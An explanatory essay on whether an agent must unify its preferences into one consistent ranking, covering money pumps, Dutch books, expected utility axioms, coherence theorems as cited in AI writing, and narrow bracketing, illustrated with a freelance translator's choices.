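# Consistent preferences and exploitation: must an agent unify its goals to act well?

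## The argument and the ideas it uses

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a company, an animal or a computer program. According to one of the field's best-known arguments, someone can offer an agent with conflicting preferences a series of choices that leaves it worse off by its own standards, so the agent has a reason to make its preferences consistent. Since the 2000s, writers on artificial intelligence have used the same reasoning to predict how advanced machines will behave. The conclusion of the most ambitious version is that an agent should merge its preferences, promises, rules and long-term projects into a single ranking of the ways the world could be.

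Suppose Ines is a freelance translator with several commitments. She accepts work from returning clients whenever they ask, delivers on the promised day, and keeps Sundays for her family. A commitment here means a rule, promise, plan or standing goal that she holds to without weighing it again in each choice. Over the years, she has come to put a different price on an hour under two of these commitments. She will give up an hour for €30 to oblige a returning client, and she will pay €50 for an hour of help to protect a deadline. A stranger who has worked out both habits becomes a returning client, buys an hour of her time for €30, and sells her an hour of help for €50 when the deadline is close. Ines now has as many free hours as before and €20 less.

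If Ines cares only about hours and money in these deals, she has made a dominated choice, because turning down both would have been better in one respect and worse in none. If she also cares about having obliged a client, it is less clear that her choice was dominated, and much of the dispute depends on whether she does.

The argument has four steps.

1. An agent must make its conflicting commitments consistent.
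2. The consistency must be global: one preference ranking has to govern all the agent's choices together, rather than one choice or one kind of choice at a time.
3. That ranking must be a preference over world states.
4. Otherwise others can model the agent, meaning that they can predict its choices from its commitments, and profit from it.

A preference is a comparative attitude. Ines prefers tea to coffee if she would choose tea when offered both. A world state is how things are at a given time, such as Ines having €500 and a free Sunday, regardless of how they came to be so. A history is the whole sequence of states and actions, including what the agent did and promised. Ines might have the €500 and the free Sunday because she finished early, or because she broke her word to a client. These two histories end in the same world state, so an agent with preferences only over final world states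 would be indifferent between them. Step 3 therefore requires much more than consistency, since whether an agent has kept a promise depends largely on the history.

### Three strengths of consistency

"Consistent" can mean several things, and the argument needs more of it as it goes on.

In the weakest sense, commitments are consistent when the agent can keep all of them together. If a returning client writes to Ines on Friday evening with three days' work due on Monday morning, her commitments are inconsistent, because she cannot accept the job, deliver it on time and also keep Sunday free. A clash like this is a defect even when nobody makes money from it. Alex Worsnip, in *What is (in)coherence?*, imagines someone who says that she intends to tell a friend about a partner's infidelity, that the only way is to phone today, and that she has no intention of phoning. This sounds like a joke,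 because a person who sees all this clearly and still will not phone does not really intend to tell the friend. Worsnip concludes that attitudes are incoherent when it is part of their nature that anyone who saw clearly that they held them all would tend to give one up. He applies this account to circular preferences too, again without assuming that anyone exploits the agent.

A stronger sense concerns the rate at which an agent gives up one thing for another. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, describes Alice, who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. Alice gave four apples for each orange she bought and took two or three for each she sold, so whatever an orange is worth to her, she would have done better to keep her fruit.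 An agent that trades at one rate throughout avoids this. Nothing in the example fixes what the rate should be, and the agent need not have a number in mind. Yudkowsky's other case is a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If he succeeds, his decisions will look as if he had put a single price on a life, say $500,000, even if he finds the idea repugnant. (The fit is rough where one option is too large for the money left.)

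Ines could pass the weak test and fail this one, because in most weeks she can keep all her commitments and the stranger still profits from her two prices.

The strongest sense is a complete ranking of all options, including gambles, that fits expected utility theory. A single exchange rate between apples and oranges does not give Alice such a ranking, because it leaves open how she would choose between things she has never traded, or between gambles.

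### Expected utility

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) introduces expected utility theory with a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Multiplying each payoff by its chance and adding the results gives the bet's expected monetary value: 0.5 × £10 + 0.5 × (−£4) = £3. But money is a poor measure of how much people want things, so the theory replaces it with utilities, numbers for how desirable the agent finds each outcome, and takes the chances from the agent's own degrees of belief. If the £4 is someone's bus fare home, she might give the win a utility of 2 and the loss a utility of −5. The bet's expected utility is then 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−5) = −1.5. Keeping her fare has a utility of 0, so she should decline the bet.

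The expected utility of an act a is EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(s, a), where Cr(s) is the agent's degree of belief in circumstance s and U(s, a) is the utility of what a would lead to in s. The sum covers every circumstance that might obtain.

Nobody has to do this arithmetic consciously for the theory to describe them. Mathematicians have proved that any agent whose preferences satisfy a few conditions, the axioms, will choose as if it were maximising expected utility. Bales works with four:

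- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Ines breaks this axiom if she prefers neither a novel nor a legal contract as her next job, and an extra €10 for the contract does not settle it. (If she were indifferent, the €10 would.) Such a pattern is a preferential gap.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. Someone who likes Rome at least as much as Paris, and Paris at least as much as Oslo, likes Rome at least as much as Oslo.
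- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, does not change which one the agent prefers. If Ines prefers tea to coffee, she also prefers a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then a gamble between A and C beats B when the chance of A is high enough, and loses to B when it is low enough. Someone who would refuse any risk of death, however tiny, to get £10 instead of £5 breaks this axiom.

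The theorem contains nothing about trades or opponents, so the claim that breaking an axiom makes an agent worse off needs a separate argument for each axiom. The usual argument is a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Riley Harris's *Summary* of Bales's paper gives a minimal example in which an agent pays $1 to swap an apple for an orange and $1 to swap back, ending up with the same apple and $2 less. The counterpart for beliefs is a Dutch book, a set of bets, each fair by the agent's own probabilities, that together guarantee a loss. Yudkowsky considers someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. That person would think 60p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 on heads, and 70p a fair price for one that pays £1 on tails. Together the tickets cost £1.30 and always return £1.

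No one has found a money pump against agents who violate continuity. Bales explains that the closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to escape a 10% risk, a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk and so on without end. That may be odd, but it does not guarantee a loss. So even if every known money pump works, avoiding sure losses does not by itself require an agent to maximize expected utility.

### Exploitation and manipulation

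Step 4 conflates two ways of profiting from an agent. Exploitation is gaining from a dominated choice that the agent was led to make. Manipulation is steering an agent by shaping its beliefs, its options or the threats it faces, whether or not its preferences are consistent. The stranger who buys Ines's hour at €30 and sells one back at €50 exploits her. A stranger manipulates her by falsely saying that a rival has offered to do the job at half the price, which leads her to cut her fee. Her preferences could be fully consistent, and cutting the fee could be sensible given what she now believes.

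Most of what people ordinarily call exploitation, like the lie about the rival, doesn't require a flaw in the structure of the victim's preferences. Bales's examples are employers who rely on economic power, fraudsters who give their victims false information, investors who understand the market better than the people they trade with, and states that threaten invasion. A money pump does require such a flaw, and whoever runs it must also know the victim's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the means to do so. For example, to profit from an agent's inconsistent preferences about a rare mineral, you must have some of the mineral to trade.

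The literature uses these words loosely. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, writes that a person with circular preferences "may be manipulated" into paying for the trades, where "exploited" would be the stricter word. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) extends the term to any case in which a system uses up resources and gets nothing it values in return, even with nobody else around. Omohundro's earlier *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) describes a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a competitor and flew at it for hours every day for a month, wasting its strength without anyone gaining from it.

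This difference limits what step 4 can take from the money pump arguments. Knowing an agent's commitments helps a manipulator as much as an exploiter. Making those commitments consistent prevents the exploiter's series of trades, but a manipulator can still lie to the agent in the same ways.

### Where the four steps come from

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey gave an early version of the argument from loss in *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926. He argued that if someone's degrees of belief broke the laws of probability, a cunning opponent could make a set of bets against them that they would lose whatever happened. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), derived expected utility from axioms about preference without appealing to loss. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) then applied the argument from loss to preferences in *Outlines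 of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, which published the first money pump. The example, which they credited to Norman Dalkey, features a Mr. S. who has circular preferences among three university posts. In *Memories of Donald Davidson*, Suppes recalls that he, Davidson and McKinsey had been discussing the philosophy of value while studying expected utility in game theory and economics.

These authors asked what a rational agent ought to prefer, and Omohundro turned the question into a prediction about machines. In a 2007 talk, Omohundro conceded that a machine that developed in some complicated way has no particular reason to obey a list of axioms, so showing that breaking them leaves the machine worse off is a stronger argument. The talk therefore recast the axioms in terms of "vulnerabilities", places where a system uses up space, time, matter or energy for no benefit by its own standards,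 and predicted that a machine able to rewrite itself would remove them. This prediction needs support beyond the theorem because, as *AI prediction case study 5* points out, a proof that inconsistent agents are exploitable does not directly imply that a machine will be driven to become consistent.

No single author appears to state all four steps as given above. Omohundro comes closest, in a talk at the AGI-08 conference. He argues that a chess machine that should also play checkers needs a utility function over outcomes to weigh the two games against each other, and that a system that does not behave as if it had such a function is open to exploitation. He adds that irrationality in a whole system often comes from conflict between parts that are each locally rational. His argument differs from the four steps in two ways. First, he discusses goals such as playing chess and playing checkers,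 which can easily be traded against each other, whereas a promise often rules out such trades. Second, the outcomes he refers to may include how things came about, so the talk does not establish that the ranking must be over world states.

Other writers supply single steps of the argument. The best support for step 1, the demand to reconcile conflicting commitments, comes from philosophers who are not concerned with exploitation. Graves (2020), in *Responsibility and the Unity of Self*, sets out Robert Brandom's view that anyone who takes on a new commitment must reconcile it with their existing ones and reject any that are incompatible, and that doing so creates a unified self. Christine Korsgaard holds a similar view. Graves doubts that this duty alone can explain why norms bind us.

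Step 2, the demand for global consistency, rests mainly on Yudkowsky's point about rates. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (AI Impacts, 2021) reconstructs the old argument similarly, as the claim that you do best to give whatever you care about consistent numerical values and maximise them. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* disputes this step, arguing that an agent can avoid wasting resources without using one utility function in every context.

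Step 3 has the weakest support of the four. AI Impacts (2021) observes that any history of behaviour fits some utility function, because a function could rate that history above every other. Consistency alone therefore cannot force an agent to care only about world states, so step 3 needs further support. Step 4, also from Omohundro, is that adversaries have an incentive to look for an agent's irrationalities and take its money.

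Those who think a consistent plan is enough accept step 1 but reject step 2, because they think an agent can avoid dominated choices by adopting a plan and carrying it out, even if no single ranking guides everything it does. Those who think commitments need not become preferences about world states reject step 3, because an agent can care about what it did and promised along the way and still be consistent.

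## The case for one consistent ranking

Defenders of the argument usually begin with preferences that run in a circle. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky grants that nobody can fault a preference for onions over pineapple, but asks whether several such preferences can be at fault together. He imagines someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No scores for the three toppings could match these preferences, because each topping would have to score higher than itself. Someone who sees no need to score pizzas may not mind that, so Yudkowsky shows how the circle can cost that person money.

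Suppose Ines has these tastes and is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza.

1. The cook offers to change it to pineapple for a penny. She prefers pineapple, so she pays.
2. Before the slice arrives, the cook offers onion instead, free of charge. She prefers onion to pineapple and accepts.
3. The cook then offers mushroom in place of the onion, again free. She prefers mushroom to onion and accepts.

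Ines has mushroom again and a penny less, so she has made a dominated choice. A greedier cook could charge for every swap and keep repeating the cycle. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a dean who charges $20 for each of three swaps between job contracts, the last of which brings back the original contract, and then starts again.

It makes no difference who gets the penny. Yudkowsky suggests thinking of the penny as the time Ines spends changing her order, time that nobody else gains. In an example he borrows from Omohundro, someone prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. Any of the six strict orderings of three toppings would have saved Ines her penny, and the argument gives no reason to choose one over another.

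The inconsistency in Alice's fruit trades is harder to notice than a circle, because each trade could be sensible for somebody. She bought two oranges at 4 apples each, then sold one for 2 apples and the other for 3, losing three apples overall. If an orange is worth r apples to her, buying at 4 makes sense only if r is at least 4, and selling at 2 makes sense only if r is at most 2. No value of r satisfies both conditions.

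Yudkowsky generalises this to any number of goods. Suppose Alice values an orange at 2 apples, a plum at 0.5 and a strawberry at 0.1. She will then give 4 strawberries for a plum (0.4 for 0.5) but refuse to give 40 strawberries for an orange and an apple (4 for 3). If no such list of values fits her trades, she could have rearranged them to end up with more of some fruit and no less of any other. A utility function in this sense is only a list of such values. They can be restated in any unit, and doubling them all doesn't change which trades she accepts.

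The same reasoning applies to the hospital administrator. Suppose he values children's lives more than old people's, so he moves money that would have saved 8 old people to save 2 children. Elsewhere in the budget, he moves money that would have saved 1 child to save 2 old people. If he makes the first move once and the second twice, he saves the same number of children as if he had moved nothing, but 4 fewer old people. Refusing to compare the two groups would not have helped him, since he compares them whenever he divides the budget. Yudkowsky offers these demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not as proofs.

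### Bets that lose whatever happens

The corresponding argument about beliefs is the Dutch book. Suppose Ines gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. A bookmaker sells her two tickets at the prices she thinks fair, 60p for one that pays £1 on heads and 70p for one that pays £1 on tails. She spends £1.30 and gets back £1 whichever way the coin lands, so she is certain to lose 30p.

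| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads ticket, price 60p | +40p | −60p |
| Tails ticket, price 70p | −70p | +30p |
| Both tickets | −30p | −30p |

With £100 tickets she would lose £30. Yudkowsky also gives a version without money, in which someone offers to take one apple and return 0.8 of an apple on heads and 0.8 on tails. By Ines's figures the offer is worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so she gives up one apple and gets back 0.8. Probabilities that add up to less than 1 are just as bad. If hers added up to 0.9, she would value a guaranteed 1.1 apples at 0.99 and refuse to give one apple for it.

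Similar bets can exploit someone whose probabilities don't combine correctly. Say Ines thinks there is a 60% chance that a client will write this week, a 70% chance that the job is urgent if one does, and a 20% chance that a client writes with an urgent job. The last figure should be 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%. A bookmaker sells her ten tickets for £6 that each pay £1 if a client writes, and ten for £7 that each pay £1 if the job is urgent, with the £7 refunded if nobody writes. He also buys ten tickets from her for £2 that each pay £1 if a client writes with an urgent job. If nobody writes, she loses £4. If a client does write, she loses £1, whether or not the job is urgent.

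An obvious objection is that no bookmaker knows Ines's beliefs or can make her bet. Yudkowsky concedes that buying and selling bets at a single price is a bad idea in practice, because anyone eager to bet against you may know something you don't. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, accepts the objection but argues that the argument was never about the danger of losing money. He says a degree of belief supports the view that certain odds are fair, even for someone who never gambles. If anyone can work out, without knowing how the world will turn out, that a set of odds guarantees a loss, then something is wrong with the odds, and with the beliefs of any one person whose beliefs support all of them.

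Christensen also considers agents with beliefs and no preferences at all. If such an agent were more confident that it will rain than that it will rain or snow, its beliefs would be defective even though it had nothing to lose. He doesn't claim to have a conclusive proof, since someone could reject the link between beliefs and fair odds. But he treats the Dutch book as a way to detect an inconsistency, and Gustafsson treats money pumps in much the same way.

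### Agents that see the trades coming

In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick pointed out a weakness in the simple money pump. If Ines can see where the swaps lead, she can refuse to trade. A defender of the money pump argument cannot reply that the cook surprises her with one offer at a time, because losing to someone who knows more than you do doesn't show that you are irrational. The pump counts against her preferences only if she knows every offer in advance.

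An agent with this knowledge can use backward induction, which means predicting what it would do at the last choice, using that prediction to make the choice before it, and so on back to the first. At the cook's last offer, Ines would swap onion for mushroom. Accepting onion at the second offer would therefore leave her with mushroom, and she would refuse because she prefers the pineapple she already has. Since she can expect to keep the pineapple, she gladly pays the first penny for it. She then stops trading, having lost nothing by her own standards.

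*Money pump with foresight* (Rabinowicz 2000) describes a pump that works even on agents who reason backwards. Such reasoning had for some time looked like a way out for people with circular preferences, and the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz had argued for it himself. In this pump, the exploiter makes three offers in all, including repeats, and repeats any offer the agent refuses. Refusing an offer therefore only holds Ines back by one step. If she accepts all three, she ends up with mushroom minus a penny, and if she refuses the first, she ends up with onion. She prefers mushroom minus a penny to onion, so she makes all three trades, knowing how they will end.

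This argument still has a gap. To decide whether to accept the first offer, Ines has to predict what she would do after refusing it. But the reasoning behind the pump implies that refusing is a mistake, and it is unclear why she should trust herself to choose well after making one. If she expects to choose badly later, the case for accepting the first offer may fail.

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) closed the gap with a simpler series of offers. The series inverts a case from *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001), in which the agent gives up a benefit instead of taking a loss. Ines again starts with mushroom and knows all the offers in advance. The decision tree has three forks, and accepting any offer ends the trading.

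- At the first fork, she can pay a penny to keep her mushroom slice and hear no more offers. If she refuses, she moves to the second fork.
- At the second fork, she can swap mushroom for onion. If she refuses, she moves to the third fork.
- At the third fork, she can swap mushroom for pineapple. If she refuses, she keeps the mushroom slice and has paid nothing.

At the third fork, she would take pineapple because she prefers it to mushroom. So her choice at the second fork is between onion and pineapple, and she would take onion. At the first fork, she is therefore choosing between mushroom minus a penny and onion. She prefers the mushroom, so she pays a penny to keep a slice she could have kept for free by refusing all three times.

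This version does not depend on what Ines would do after a mistake. Suppose refusing at the first fork were rational. She would then reach the second fork still trusting herself to choose rationally. If refusing there were rational too, she would expect to take pineapple at the third fork. But she prefers the onion in front of her, so refusing at the second fork is irrational and she would take the onion. She would rather have had the mushroom and lost the penny, so refusing at the first fork was irrational too. This contradicts the supposition, so she must pay the penny.

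The sum could be large. Suppose that for each pair of neighboring toppings in her circle, Ines would still choose the one she prefers if it cost a cent more than the other, however much both cost. The exploiter can then build a longer tree that starts with an offer to keep the mushroom for just over $1,000,000. The next offer is onion for a cent less, then pineapple for another cent less, and so on round the circle. Ines reasons back from the end and accepts the first offer.

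One might defend her by saying that she could never have got the free slice, since she cannot make her later self refuse the pineapple. Gustafsson agrees that paying seems rational given her preferences. He objects to the preferences themselves, because their circular structure is why her later self would not cooperate.

A more radical defence is that Ines may dislike having paid for a slice she could have kept for free, and so prefer onion to mushroom in that case. Gustafsson replies that if any difference between outcomes can count, no series of choices is ever inconsistent. He therefore counts only differences that a rational agent may care about, and he excludes the lost chance of a free slice as a sunk cost. The argument depends heavily on this restriction, and being in the past doesn't seem enough to exclude a difference, because a broken promise is also in the past by the time Ines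 chooses and a rational agent may care about it.

Rabinowicz, who found the first of these pumps, still doubts that they prove irrationality. He suggests that rationality in action is a local requirement, not a global one, and that each of Ines's actions is reasonable at the point where she takes it. Gustafsson rules this out by relying on the principle that if a set of preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation. Without this principle, whether Ines is rational would depend on which cooks she happened to meet.

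### From circles to transitivity

Preferences can avoid circles without being transitive. Gustafsson imagines someone who cares only about the taste of their coffee and can't detect a difference of one lump of sugar. This person is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one. The three-fork tree doesn't work against them because two of the comparisons are ties, and the drinker can refuse to swap one option for another they like equally.

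Gustafsson turns the ties into a cycle of preferences using three tickets. Each ticket gives its holder a cup of coffee, and the roll of a die determines which cup.

| Roll | First ticket | Second ticket | Third ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| 3 or 4 | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| 5 or 6 | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

On a roll of 1 or 2, the first ticket gives a better cup than the second, and on every other roll they tie, so the drinker should prefer the first. For the same reason, the drinker should prefer the second ticket to the third and the third to the first. These strict preferences form a circle, so the exploiter can use the three-fork tree. This argument adds the assumption that a ticket is preferable if it is at least as good on every roll and better on some.

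Adding dice to a money pump does not help exploit someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, but has a preferential gap between A and C. Gustafsson's argument for transitivity therefore depends on completeness, which he defends with a separate and more disputed pump. Without completeness, he can still rule out any cycle of preferences and ties that contains at least one strict preference.

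### The pump for independence

People often violate independence, and many think they are right to. Yudkowsky adapts an example that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. The first choice is between $1 million for certain and a 90% chance of $5 million. The second is between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million. Most people take the certain million in the first and the 45% chance in the second. But the second choice is equivalent to a coin flip that gives nothing on heads and the first choice on tails.

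No utilities fit both preferences. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second requires 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m), and doubling both sides gives 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first. In effect, Ines has to decide whether an extra $4 million would improve her life by more than a ninth as much as the first million would, and use the same answer in both choices.

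Yudkowsky's pump uses a switch with two positions, A for the million and B for the 90% gamble. The switch starts at A, and Ines gets the selected option only if a coin lands tails. Before the flip, she pays a penny to move the switch to B, since she prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If the coin lands tails, she pays another penny to move it back, since she now prefers the certain million. She has then spent two cents, and the switch is where it started. But the pump fails if Ines foresees that she will move the switch back, because she then has no reason to move it in the first place.

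In Gustafsson's version, Ines starts with the 45% chance of $5 million, and the exploiter offers to let her lock it in for $1. If she refuses and the coin lands tails, he will offer to swap her 90% gamble for a certain million. She knows she would accept, so refusing gives her a 50% chance of $1 million. She prefers the 45% chance of $5 million, even minus a dollar, so she pays. Whatever happens, she is a dollar poorer than if she had refused both offers.

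For this to count against her preferences, several things have to be true:

- Ines predicts her own later choices correctly, at least at points she can reach without a mistake.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could keep for free.
- Her preferences are strong enough that she would pay some small sum to act on them.
- At each point, only the options still open to her matter.

The argument depends most on the last assumption, which requires Ines, once the coin has landed tails, to choose as if there had never been a coin. Defenders of planning reject this assumption because someone who had planned to refuse both offers and stuck to the plan would pay nothing.

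This pump does not depend on completeness or transitivity, but it works only on people who reverse their preference when the coin is added. Expected utility theory also excludes people who go from a preference to a tie. Gustafsson shows that a small change turns the tie into a reversal. If Ines prefers A to B but is indifferent between the two mixtures, he makes A slightly worse, so little that she still prefers it to B. She now prefers the mixture containing B to the one containing the worsened A, so she can be pumped as before. This step does require completeness and transitivity, and it also assumes that worsening one possible outcome of a gamble makes the whole gamble worse.

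Allais's original figures require a different money pump because they do not by themselves violate this version of independence. People choose $1 million for certain over a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also choose a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. Gustafsson supposes that someone with these preferences holds a coin flip between the two rejected options. After the flip, they will pay to swap the option they get for the one they prefer to it. But a coin flip between the two rejected options and a coin flip between the two preferred options both give a 5% chance of $5 million and a 50% chance of $1 million. The later payment therefore doesn't improve their overall odds, and someone who foresees it would rather pay a smaller sum now to avoid it, even though they could have had the same odds for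 free by refusing every offer.

### A theorem without trades

Critics often object that nobody makes such offers. John Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* involves no offers or opponents. Its setting has a fixed number of time steps. At each step, the current state of the world and the agent's action fully determine the next state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Only the final state has value.

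A van can drive each day to any of three depots, in Leeds, York and Hull, and its policy is to stay where it is. If it starts in Leeds, it ends there, even though it could have reached York or Hull. So the policy is optimal only if Leeds is at least as good a place to end up as the other two. The same reasoning applies to York and Hull, so all three must be equally good, in which case every policy is optimal. Under any goal that makes some depots better than others, the van does worse than it could from at least one starting point.

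The general result concerns revealed preferences, meaning what the agent picks when two options are both within reach. Each earlier state has the value of the best final state it can lead to. Working back from the end, this value is V(s, t) = max V(s′, t+1), where s′ ranges over the states the agent can reach from s in one step. An optimal policy always moves to a state with the highest available value. If a policy sometimes moves to X when it could have moved to Y, and sometimes to Y when it could have moved to X, it can be optimal only if V(X) = V(Y), which means the best final states that X and Y can lead to are equally valuable.

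One reversal therefore shows only that two final states must have equal value for the policy to be optimal. If a chain of reversals links all the final states, the policy can be optimal only for a goal that values them all equally. Wentworth's theorem also shows that if the chain leaves some final states unlinked, the policy is optimal for some goal that values final states unequally. He expects the result to extend to near-optimal policies, where a reversal would show that two values are nearly equal.

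Wentworth calls the theorem a toy mainly because it leaves out uncertainty. If the agent is unsure which state it is in, the proof no longer works. The theorem also depends on restricting the agent's preferences to final states. If the agent can value what happens at each step, every policy is optimal for some set of preferences, because one can always assign a large enough reward to whatever the policy does. For example, staying put is optimal for a van that values staying put. Wentworth concludes that consistency is a demanding condition for agents that pursue distant results but a trivial one for agents that care about immediate results.

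A commenter objects that the post starts by assigning each outcome a value, whereas such theorems usually start from preferences and have to derive the values. This seriously limits the argument about commitments, because the theorem describes what an agent must do if it cares only about the final world state, but not why it should care only about that.

### What the cited theorems prove

Writers on AI often present the argument as settled mathematics, citing "coherence theorems". In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley reviewed the theorems usually cited and found none stating that an agent is liable to make dominated choices unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility.

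| Result | What it takes for granted | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | The probabilities of outcomes | An agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy the four axioms |
| Savage | No probabilities, only preferences | Preferences that satisfy a set of axioms fit expected utility, with probabilities derived from the preferences |
| Complete class theorem | Complete and transitive preferences | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that give every circumstance a chance |
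| Dutch book arguments | Bets at the agent's own odds | An agent is open to a sure loss if and only if its beliefs break the rules of probability |

The first two results establish when a certain description fits an agent, but they don't show what happens to an agent it doesn't fit. Showing that such an agent would lose something takes a money pump argument, which depends on assumptions that someone can reject. The Dutch book arguments also involve losses, but they constrain beliefs rather than preferences.

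The complete class theorem comes closest to making this case. Yudkowsky, who credits it to the statistician Abraham Wald, calls it the real argument for expected utility but says he doesn't know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. Suppose Ines decides from a new client's first email whether to ask for a deposit. Her rule is dominated if another rule would serve her at least as well with both honest and dishonest clients, and better with one of the two kinds. By the theorem, the rules that are not dominated are those that maximise expected utility for some probabilities of meeting each kind of client. But the theorem applies only if Ines can already rank all the possible results, so it does not apply if she has a preferential gap between losing a client and losing a fee.

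Thornley also traces the claim back to Omohundro, who tried to derive expected utility from avoiding losses alone. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooks completeness and continuity, and so mistakes a ban on cyclic preferences for full transitivity.

In the comments, one defender replied that every theorem has premises, and proved a small theorem about money pumps. It concerns an agent with a price for moving from any possible world to any other. If no round trip costs the agent money, its preferences are not circular. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but not the kind he had been looking for, because it rules out only circular preferences and does not show that the agent maximises expected utility. He also agreed that the claim becomes a theorem if the premises include complete and transitive preferences. Another commenter maintained that the title was wrong, and that critics would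 need a more compelling argument against completeness.

So the two sides agree on most of the mathematics but disagree about completeness. Thornley thinks an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid ever making a dominated choice if it follows a suitable policy. Yudkowsky's broader defence is that many separate results, each linking one kind of self-defeating behaviour to one kind of consistency, support expected utility, and that no rival has comparable support. This is a fair point about circular preferences and probabilities, where the losses are real and the premises modest. It is a weaker argument for a complete ranking, because the first three results in the table all assume completeness.

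### What follows if the assumptions hold

If Gustafsson's assumptions are correct, including those behind his money pump for completeness, a rational agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence. For continuity he has only what he calls almost a money pump, in which the exploiter collects a fixed sum at an arbitrarily small risk of having to hand something over. An agent that ranks gambles by their worst outcomes first can satisfy the other three axioms, and nobody can pump it for a sure loss. Accepting the continuity argument as well leads to expected utility theory, at least for gambles with a finite number of outcomes. If we reject completeness, the only remaining requirements are to avoid cyclic preferences and not to reverse a preference when a coin flip is added.

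The ranking covers final outcomes, which Gustafsson defines as descriptions of the world that capture everything the agent cares about. This is broader than a world state. Unless the rule about sunk costs forbids it, Ines can rank €500 and a kept promise above €500 and a broken one, and none of the money pumps described here would exploit her. The conclusion is only about what is rational. Gustafsson says he isn't trying to show that circular preferences are likely to have bad effects, or that anyone will face one of his decision trees.

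Ines also doesn't need a complete list of everything she might want. On Gustafsson's account, preferring one option to another means being disposed to rank it higher if one were to compare them. He likens this to a calculator, which uses a method to work out each sum when needed instead of storing all the answers. His argument requires her to have a method that gives an answer for every pair of options, and those answers must be consistent with one another.

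## The case for judging all commitments together

An agent with fully consistent preferences can still lose money if it makes each choice separately and ignores how the choices combine. Economists call this narrow bracketing, as opposed to broad bracketing, which means comparing whole combinations of choices. The losses from narrow bracketing are the best evidence for step 2 of the argument, that one ranking has to govern all of an agent's choices together.

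The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic example in 1981, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked people to read two decisions and then make both.

- In the first decision, option A is a sure gain of $240, and option B is a 25% chance of gaining $1,000 and a 75% chance of gaining nothing.
- In the second, option C is a sure loss of $750, and option D is a 75% chance of losing $1,000 and a 25% chance of losing nothing.

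*Revealing Choice Bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2020) reports that 73% of Tversky and Kahneman's subjects chose A and D. Each choice is easy to defend on its own. A is worth $10 less than B on average, a small price for certainty. D loses the same amount as C on average but leaves a chance of losing nothing. Adding up the amounts, however, shows that A and D are a poor choice as a pair.

| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
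|---|---|---|
| A and D | gain $240 | lose $760 |
| B and C | gain $250 | lose $750 |

The odds are the same in both rows, and choosing B and C leaves people $10 better off in each outcome. When Tversky and Kahneman offered the two combinations in this form, everyone chose B and C.

The loss is less certain than in a money pump. If separate draws settle B and D, there is a 3 in 16 chance that D turns out well and B badly, in which case A and D gains $240 while B and C loses $750. But it is just as likely that B turns out well and D badly. Someone who cares only about the possible payoffs and their probabilities has no reason to choose A and D. B and C has first-order stochastic dominance over A and D, meaning that it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given sum and a better chance of reaching some. This report uses "dominated" in this sense below.

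Part of the effect here comes from whether the options are worded as gains or losses, which also affects language models. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) found that all six models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the options were worded as losses rather than gains.

### Why almost any attitude to risk will do

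People who choose A and D are cautious about gains and willing to gamble to avoid a loss. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, proved that narrow bracketing can lead to dominated choices even without this mixture of attitudes. If someone brackets narrowly and does not have constant absolute risk aversion, there is a pair of independent two-option choices in which they will pick a dominated combination. Constant absolute risk aversion means that a person's attitude to a gamble stays the same when a fixed sum is added to all its prizes.

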